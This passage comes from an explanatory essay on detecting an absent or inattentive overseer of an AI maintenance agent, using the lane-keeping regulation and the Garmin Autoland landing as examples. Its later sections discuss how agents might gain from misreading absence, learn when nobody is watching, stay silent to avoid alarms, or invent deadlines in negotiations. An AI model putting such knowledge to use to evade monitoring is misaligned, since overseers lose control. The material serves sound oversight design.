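*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) makes this kind of escalation a legal condition for approving automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorway-type roads without further input from the driver. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a *transition demand*. If the driver doesn't take over, it performs a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which is meant to keep the danger to traffic low and can bring the car to a stop.

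The version adopted in 2020, for speeds up to 60 km/h, also regulates how the car judges whether the driver could respond. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs have each shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. The signs may include blinking, a conscious movement of the head or body, and use of controls that only the driver can reach. If the signs are missing, the car must give a warning at once, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. The minimum risk manoeuvre starts no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand.

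A car that waits as long as allowed before making the demand therefore starts the manoeuvre at least 55 seconds after the last adequate sign of the driver. At 60 km/h, it travels over 900 metres in that time.

The car's rule presumes that the driver is unavailable unless it gets fresh evidence every half minute, whereas the maintenance agent starts with a 95% belief that the engineer is available and lowers it only in response to silence. The car's rule is reasonable for someone sitting in front of a camera in a moving car. Applied to an on-call engineer at night, it would report her absent whenever she slept, and the harness would have to wake her to confirm that she was available.

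Requiring two signs also offers less protection than it seems to if the same problem can hide both. For example, one camera may track both a driver's blinks and head movements, and bright sunlight could hide both. Pairing the camera with a sensor on the steering wheel would be safer. A driver who blinks and moves may still be absorbed in a film, which is presumably one reason the regulation requires the car to suspend its entertainment displays as soon as it issues a transition demand.

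The manoeuvre doesn't depend on why the driver failed to respond. It is suitable if the driver has fainted and tolerable if the driver was only two seconds too slow. A designer who can find a similarly harmless response for an agent can let the agent act with much less certainty that its overseer is unable to respond.

### Two pilots whom a computer declared incapacitated

In an emergency, Garmin Autoland can take over a small aircraft, choose an airport and land. According to the *Emergency Autoland Overview* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, a person can switch it on with a button. It can also switch itself on after it has stabilised an aircraft that was flying erratically, or after the aircraft has finished an automatic descent following a loss of cabin pressure. Before switching itself on in either case, it checks whether a pilot responds.

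The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) describes the sequence after a pressure loss. The autopilot starts the descent, and Autoland activates if nobody has switched off the descent mode by the time the aircraft reaches a set altitude. The crew has about two minutes to cancel Autoland before it begins to steer, and can cancel it at any later time by pressing the autopilot disconnect button. The system then announces "pilot incapacitation" over the radio.

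On 20 December 2025, Autoland made its first landing outside tests and demonstrations. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when the cabin lost pressure. The aircraft landed safely near Denver after broadcasting that its pilot was incapacitated.

The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, denied this. In *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*, Thurber quotes the company's statement that the reports of incapacitation were "incorrect" and came solely from the automated messages. The company said that the pilots put on oxygen masks immediately and that the system engaged automatically when the cabin altitude passed safe limits. The pilots then chose to leave it on because of cloud, ice, mountains, the unexplained pressure loss and the all-or-nothing design of the emergency systems.

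An operator has an interest in defending its crew, and The Air Current, an aviation news service, reported that the pilots had not spoken publicly. But other evidence supports the operator's statement. Niles's *New Recordings Include King Air Autoland Pilot Transmissions* reports that another pilot in the area recorded what appears to be a crew member speaking on the emergency frequency. AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado* describes a video showing two people who had left the aircraft unaided, and nobody needed medical treatment. The pilots were almost certainly conscious. The loss of cabin pressure triggered Autoland, and the crew decided not to cancel it.

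In effect, the detector treated the lack of a cancellation as a sign that the pilot was incapacitated. But a crew member who wants the system to continue and one who has passed out both leave the button alone, so this signal can't distinguish between them. The crew also found that they could transmit only on the emergency frequency while Autoland was engaged. According to the Civil Aviation Authority, when somebody on board speaks, the system delays its own messages for at least 30 seconds and then carries on. It does this because Garmin expected frightened passengers to use the radio, and hearing a passenger doesn't show whether the pilot is conscious. As a result, the system didn't change its announcement when the crew spoke, even though their speech was the clearest evidence that they were conscious.

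Weighing the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a missed emergency still favours a low threshold for taking control. Phil Straub, a Garmin executive, told The Air Current that a flight that loses its crew has quite a low chance of ending well. A conscious pilot can cancel with one button, so a false alarm does comparatively little harm. It can still disrupt other traffic, as controllers cleared the airspace and expected the airport to stay closed for at least 30 to 60 minutes.

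The wording of the announcement is harder to defend. "No pilot has cancelled the automatic landing" would have been true, and controllers would have known that someone might still be operating the aircraft's radios. When the maintenance agent calls the colleague at 03:00, it should likewise say that the engineer hasn't answered for an hour and that the link tests passed, since he may know that she is on a train.

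Daleo (2026) reports in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that this was still the only recorded real-world activation ten months later. One case can illustrate an error without showing how often the system makes one.

### Cancelling the alarm

Readers of Niles's article disagreed about whether the crew's voices should have counted. One pointed out that a pilot short of oxygen can feel well and confident, and argued that it shouldn't be easy for such a pilot to take back control. Another suggested a blood-oxygen sensor as an independent check. The same problem arises in a milder form with the engineer at 03:10, when she is just awake enough to tap a button.

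Suppose the detector puts the probability that she won't deal with the request at 90%. It sends a challenge, and she taps "I'm looking at it". An engineer who is going to deal with the request would do that 90% of the time, but 30% of those who aren't would also tap, half asleep, and drop off again. These numbers are made up too. The probability is then

0.9 × 0.3 ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 75%

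so one tap is far too little to cancel the alarm. If she then types the correct answer to a question about the request, which 95% of the first group and 5% of the second would manage, the probability falls to 14%. It is reasonable to keep the colleague on the line until she has actually decided.

The evidence that cancels an alarm should match the condition that caused it.

- **After an absence,** the harness should look for an authenticated reply that shows she has read the current request. A late approval of an older one shows only that she was there when she sent it.
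- **After a link fault,** it should send test messages all the way out and back by the repaired route, for long enough to outlast the kind of interruption that caused the alarm. A reply that arrives by another route shows that the engineer is available but doesn't show that the original link works.
- **After inattention,** it needs several good decisions. In the earlier example with seeded items, two wrong approvals raised the probability of inattention to 88%. One correct rejection lowers it only to 61%, a second to 26% and a third to 7%.

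The threshold for cancelling the alarm should also be lower than the threshold for raising it. If both are 50%, a probability that drifts between 48% and 52% will start and stop the alarm repeatedly, and each change may send another message to a colleague. If the detector instead raises the alarm at 50% and cancels it at 10%, the alarm stays on until the evidence has changed substantially. The drawback is that false alarms last longer.

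The engineer should not have to pass any of these tests before the agent obeys a stop order. If she writes "stop" at 03:10, the agent should stop at once, even if the detector still reports her absent, because obeying a confused stop order usually does much less harm than ignoring a sound one. Similarly, the regulation on lane keeping and the Autoland system let the driver or pilot take back control at any time without first proving fitness. The agent should require more evidence that she is alert before acting on her approval to delete the only backups, since a half-asleep mistake would be permanent.

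By then two people may be answering. If the colleague rejected the deletion at 03:08 and the engineer approves it at 03:12, the harness shouldn't follow the later message just because the alarm has ended. It should keep the backups, show each person the other's answer, and record which of them now makes the decision.

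## Testing the detector and deciding who should run it

Most of the error rates in the running example are made up. Before the company relies on its detector, someone has to measure how often it is wrong, and waiting for real failures would take too long. *When Messages Go Wrong*, a 2026 study of faults in messages between agents, notes that many such faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for, so testers cause them deliberately.

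### Causing each failure on purpose

A tester can create four conditions, each with a known right answer:

| Test | How to create it | Correct report |
|---|---|---|
| Planned absence | The engineer ignores the agent from a randomly chosen time | Absent, while a colleague can still decide |
| Cut link | A program blocks requests on the way out or replies on the way back | Link fault |
| Delayed delivery | The program holds a message for a random time | Working if the reply still arrives before the deadline, degraded if not |
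| Automatic approval | The engineer approves everything without reading it | Inattentive |

The agent must not know when a planned absence will happen. If it can read about the test in the engineer's calendar, a quick alarm doesn't show that it can detect an absence. The absence should also resemble a real one. An engineer who ignores her phone but keeps typing on her laptop produces heartbeats that a sleeping engineer wouldn't, so the test would overstate how often the detector misses a sleeping engineer. A colleague should be available during the test to handle anything that can't wait.

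A tester can create the link faults with software. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and delays or silently drops some requests. It picks the faults at random using a fixed seed, so a tester can repeat the same sequence if the agent makes the same calls, and it logs every fault it causes. A similar program could sit between the harness and the messaging service. It should block each direction separately, because a missing delivery receipt can reveal a fault on the way to the overseer but not one on the way back.

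Tests of delayed delivery should include delays that end before the deadline and delays that end after it. If the program holds the engineer's prompt reply until 04:10, the channel is degraded even though the engineer did everything right.

For automatic approvals, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends what amount to seeded items. These test the engineer when she is working normally, and the detector when the tester has told her to approve everything. Someone pretending to be careless may tap faster and more evenly than someone who is tired, which would make the detector look better than it is. So on some shifts, the tester should ask her to wait up to a minute before each tap.

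Normal periods must come between the failures, and they should include the harmless cases that are easiest to mistake for failures, such as a careful 40-minute review, a run of familiar restarts approved in seconds, or an evening when the engineer has shut her laptop but is answering on her phone. Without these cases, the measured false alarm rate will be too low.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a paired design that would work well for testing the detector. Each task has one version in which the agent should act and one in which it should hold back, and the agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly. A pair could be two nights with identical records until 02:40, when the engineer answers on the first night but not on the second. To pass, the detector must raise no alarm on the first night and raise one in time on the second. A detector that always or never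 raises an alarm would therefore score zero.

The tester also has to check that each planned failure took place. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a test of agents with faulty tools, two kinds of fault occurred in only 71% and 74% of their trials, because they required the agent to call a particular tool. The researchers left out every trial without a fault, which reduced 1,920 trials to 1,694. Similarly, an engineer who is supposed to be absent for the test may forget and answer a request. If the detector then reports that the channel works, it is right, and the tester shouldn't count that as a missed detection. The fault-injection software in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) writes what happened to a separate record. A tester who keeps such a record must make sure the detector can't read it.

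After collecting a few weeks of logs, the tester can replay them with different thresholds, which is much less work than running new tests. But a replay can't test a new challenge query, because nobody knows how the engineer would have answered a message she never received.

### What to report

If the agent sends 140 requests a week and the engineer is available for 133 of them, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of those 133 will raise nearly seven false alarms a week. If each false alarm wakes a colleague, the team will probably switch the detector off.

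**Missed detections for each condition.** An overall miss rate can hide poor performance on one condition. Suppose a test includes 40 planned absences, 40 cut links and 40 shifts of automatic approval, and the detector misses 2 absences, no cut links and 36 shifts, or 32% overall. If the tester adds another 360 cut links, which are easy to create, and the detector catches them all, the overall rate falls to 8%, but the detector is no better at noticing inattention. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), monitoring software for robots detected 61.3% of rule violations overall, but only 24.8% of those in which a robot came too close to a person.

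The test report should give the median detection delay, the slowest cases and the number of alarms that came too late to help. Each delay should be measured from the start of the failure, not from the agent's first request. Beside the median, the tester should state how many failures the detector never caught, because these have no delay and leaving them out makes a poor detector look fast.

An alarm is also only the start of getting help. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests measuring how long someone takes to acknowledge a handover, how long it is until that person is competently in control, and what the agent does in the meantime. A colleague who answers the phone at 03:01 may not understand the problem with the backups until 03:25.

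### Why half the alarms can be false

Suppose the detector catches 95% of absences and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other requests. In 1,000 requests with 50 absences, it raises

0.95 × 50 = 47.5 correct alarms

0.05 × 950 = 47.5 false alarms

so only half of its alarms are right. Available engineers are 19 times as common as absent ones, so a small error rate among them produces as many alarms as a high success rate among the absences.

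*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) traces the same warning in computer security to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson, and argues that people still don't appreciate how low a false-alarm rate has to be. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise the share of correct alarms from 50% to 83%, while catching every absence would raise it only to 51%.

The share also depends on how common absence is:

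| Requests on which the overseer is absent | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1%, the engineer by day | 16% |
| 5%, her overall rate | 50% |
| 21%, the engineer at night | 83% |
| 50%, a test with equal numbers of each | 95% |

The last row can mislead anyone reading test results. Testers often use equal numbers of absences and normal cases because this measures both kinds of error efficiently. But if 95% of alarms are right in such a test, the share will be lower in real use, where absences are rarer. Testers should recalculate it with the absence rate from the real log.

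That rate can be far from 5%. *Having Lunch Now* (2025), a study of 12 people using an agent that started conversations about their daily plans, found that 109 of 336 conversations (32%) ended with the agent's last message unanswered. Nobody was waiting for an approval, and some of these people had lost interest, so the rate for an on-call engineer could be quite different and should be measured separately for each use.

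A detector may be worth having even if half its alarms are false. If a missed absence does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold from the previous section is 10%, well below the 50% chance that the overseer is absent when this detector raises an alarm.

### What 300 trials without a false alarm prove

Now suppose the detector raises no false alarms in 300 trials with an available engineer. The true rate may still be above zero. If it is r, the chance of 300 clean trials is

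(1 − r)³⁰⁰

With r = 1%, that comes to 4.9%. Any higher rate would make a clean record even less likely, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 1%.

This is the *rule of three*, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If nothing happens in n trials, the upper 95% limit is about 3 ÷ n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, about −3.0. For other confidence levels, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a more flexible formula. At 99% confidence, the limit for 300 trials is about 1.5%.

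A rate of 1% would mean about four false alarms every three weeks. To show with 95% confidence that the detector averages no more than one false alarm every four weeks, it would have to run for three times as long, or 12 weeks, without a false alarm.

It is harder to show that missed detections are rare, because each trial needs a real failure. Even if the detector catches all 20 of the engineer's planned absences, it may still miss up to 14% of absences. Getting that limit down to 1% would take about 300 planned absences.

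The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble normal use. Three hundred requests over one quiet weekend show little about a night when the mobile network is overloaded. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the safety of medical treatments, advises readers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harmful events when a report says there were none. For the detector, this means someone has to check each alarm against what the engineer was doing. If the designer adjusts the threshold until the old trials contain no errors, those trials can't count as proof, and the new threshold has to be tested on new ones.

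### Tests of agents in 2025 and 2026

No public test from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure whether an agent notices that its overseer can no longer respond, though a small or very recent one would be easy to miss.

The closest test is Proactivity-Gym, from *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026). It puts an agent through seven to ten simulated days with a simulated user who sleeps and is unavailable at other times. During these periods, the agent's messages don't arrive and its approval requests get no decision. The paper scores 23 combinations of model and harness on work quality, prioritization and how well they respected the user's wishes about approval. None of the scores measures whether the agent noticed that the user was unavailable.

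This would be fairly easy to add, since the simulator already tracks when the user is available. Fixed rules determine whether the simulated user approves a request, and a language model only writes the reply, so the correct answer is always known. But an agent could learn the simulator's sleep schedule, and a good score wouldn't show that it could tell when a real person is unavailable.

In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) varied whether a simulated user took part in 11,200 simulated negotiations. Agents got better deals when the user took part, but their misconduct towards the other side, such as inventing a deadline, roughly doubled. When the user sent only fixed, neutral messages, the better deals disappeared but the misconduct persisted. The study doesn't test detection, because the agent never had to work out whether the user was present.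 It does suggest that an agent's conduct can change even when its overseer contributes almost nothing, so a tester should record what the agent does in each condition as well as whether the detector was right.

*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) describes a related property, "anchor-absence resilience", which is a system's ability to continue safely, reduce its activity or wait in a controlled way while the person responsible is temporarily unavailable. This measures how well a system copes with an absence, so a system that is always cautious could score well without ever noticing one.

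### The case for letting the agent judge

Ordinary code should compute elapsed time whoever runs the detector. The dispute is over who interprets evidence that a clock can't settle.

The agent knows what it asked, and it has seen how many files the backups contain and what depends on them. It can therefore tell that checking them might take 40 minutes, even if the harness puts the request in the same category as a restart.

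The agent can also read the replies. If the engineer writes "on a train, will look tonight", a timer stops because a reply has arrived, but the agent can see that nobody will decide by 04:00. If the agent asks which of two backup sets to delete and she answers "yes", it can tell that she hasn't answered the question, even though the reply has the right identifier and a valid signature. It could then ask where the other copy is, and judge her answer even if no programmer expected the wording.

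These advantages depend on the model using what it knows, and the evidence that models do so is discouraging. In the TicToc experiments described earlier, no model scored above 65% even with timestamps. The best of the 17 models that Liu and colleagues tested got both halves of a pair right only 59.5% of the time. Neither study involved a missing overseer, and newer models may do better, but a designer shouldn't assume that a model will notice something just because it has the evidence.

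### The case for separate software

Separate software here means a program whose code, settings and records the agent can't change. It could be a set of fixed rules or another language model.

**The agent may gain from the wrong answer.** If training rewards an agent for finishing tasks, it gains from whichever report lets it continue, and that depends on the system:

- *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) lets an agent attach a default answer to a question, which applies if the person doesn't reply in time. There, the agent gains if the person counts as absent.
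- *GenericAgent* (2026) describes a session in which the agent began choosing its own work after the system found that the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. Its limits ruled out payments, publishing and destructive changes, but absence still gave it more freedom.
- *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) suspends the agent until the approver responds. There, the agent gains from finding an approval in an ambiguous message such as "OK, seen this".

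The agent doesn't need to intend any of this. If reading "OK, seen this" as permission leads to more finished tasks, training on finished tasks will reinforce that reading. This is an argument from incentives, not a measured effect. A designer can weaken the incentive by ensuring that neither report gives the agent permission to act. If the maintenance agent needs a person's approval for the deletion whether or not the engineer is absent, it gains less by misjudging her.

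**The agent's errors may coincide.** Suppose that on nights when the channel is degraded, the agent makes a dangerous proposal 2% of the time and the detector misses the problem 5% of the time. If the two errors are unrelated, they coincide on one such night in 1,000. If whatever causes the bad proposal also makes the detector fail every time, they coincide on one such night in 50. An agent that has misread a log and believes the backups are spare copies may just as easily misread the engineer's worried reply.

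Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that the system that acted may also produce the explanation and the check used to justify its action. They audited 63 public papers and documents about agents and found clear evidence of an independent check in only four, though more systems may have checks that developers haven't made public. In Joshi's harness, the surrounding program rather than the model determines whether anyone is watching a turn, but Joshi classes that rule as believed and not yet fully tested.

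**The agent would learn when nobody is watching.** If the agent runs a good detector, it knows when a harmful action is least likely to meet resistance. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. This doesn't show that they behave worse when their overseer is away, and the negotiating agents misbehaved more when a user took part. Still, it makes little sense to give an agent this information if it doesn't need it. Separate software could run the detector and tell the agent to hold the deletion, without giving a reason. This protection is limited because the agent can still see that nobody has replied.

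Separate software also has faults. Fixed rules would accept "yes" as an answer to the question about the two backup sets. A second language model could recognise the problem, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent if the two are the same model or closely related. The robot monitor described above missed 38.7% of violations despite being separate. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* also notes that if such a monitor crashes, the system must either continue without it or stop everything. Its own design stops everything, which could cause failures when time is short, according to the paper. For the maintenance agent, stopping protects the backups but lets the disk fill up, so the harness should at least call a person when the detector stops running.

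The Human Escalation Mechanism draft also puts its fatigue rule outside the agent. That rule doesn't catch stock reasons, but an agent could.

### Letting the agent raise an alarm but not clear it

As a compromise, both the agent and the separate software could raise an alarm, but only the software could clear it. If the engineer replies that she is on a train, the agent can raise the alarm at once, even though her reply would have stopped a timer. The alarm then stays on until the software has the evidence described in the previous section, such as an authenticated answer to the current request.

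*HERA* (2026), which tests an agent that measures quantum devices, uses a similar rule. If the agent has any concern about the equipment's safety, it stops, notifies the operator and returns to a mode in which the operator runs each step. Only the operator can let it work alone again. Having a person clear the alarm is safer than having software do it, if the person is available. When the alarm is about the operator's absence, somebody else or a program has to clear it.

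The compromise still uses the agent's ability to read replies, but stops the agent from dismissing an alarm that is holding up its work. It also limits the damage from shared faults, because a confused agent can't cancel an alarm the software has raised.

It doesn't make the agent report a problem. If an alarm would stop its work, the agent still gains by staying silent, and the software has to catch the problem alone. This matters most when the overseer is inattentive, because fixed rules are worst at detecting inattention. It also doesn't stop the agent from finding out when nobody is watching, because the agent helps to judge whether anyone is.

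The compromise makes things worse in systems that give the agent more freedom when its user is away. An agent that gets a default answer or may act as it chooses during an absence could raise a false alarm, keep working, and benefit because the alarm is hard to clear. The rule is therefore safe only where an alarm reduces what the agent may do.

False alarms will also increase. If the agent and the software each raise false alarms on 5% of requests, independently of each other, together they will raise them on 9.75%, or about 13 a week instead of seven. If each also catches 95% of absences independently, together they will catch 99.75%, but only 35% of the alarms will be correct. In practice they rely on some of the same evidence, so their alarms will overlap more, and combining them will add fewer false alarms and fewer detections.

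To find out whether the agent adds enough to justify its extra alarms, a designer can score the same test nights with the software alone, the agent alone and both together. If the agent detects inattention on several shifts where the software missed it, the extra alarms may be worth the interruptions. If it adds mostly false alarms, it can still pass its observations to the software as one more signal, weighted by how often they have been right.
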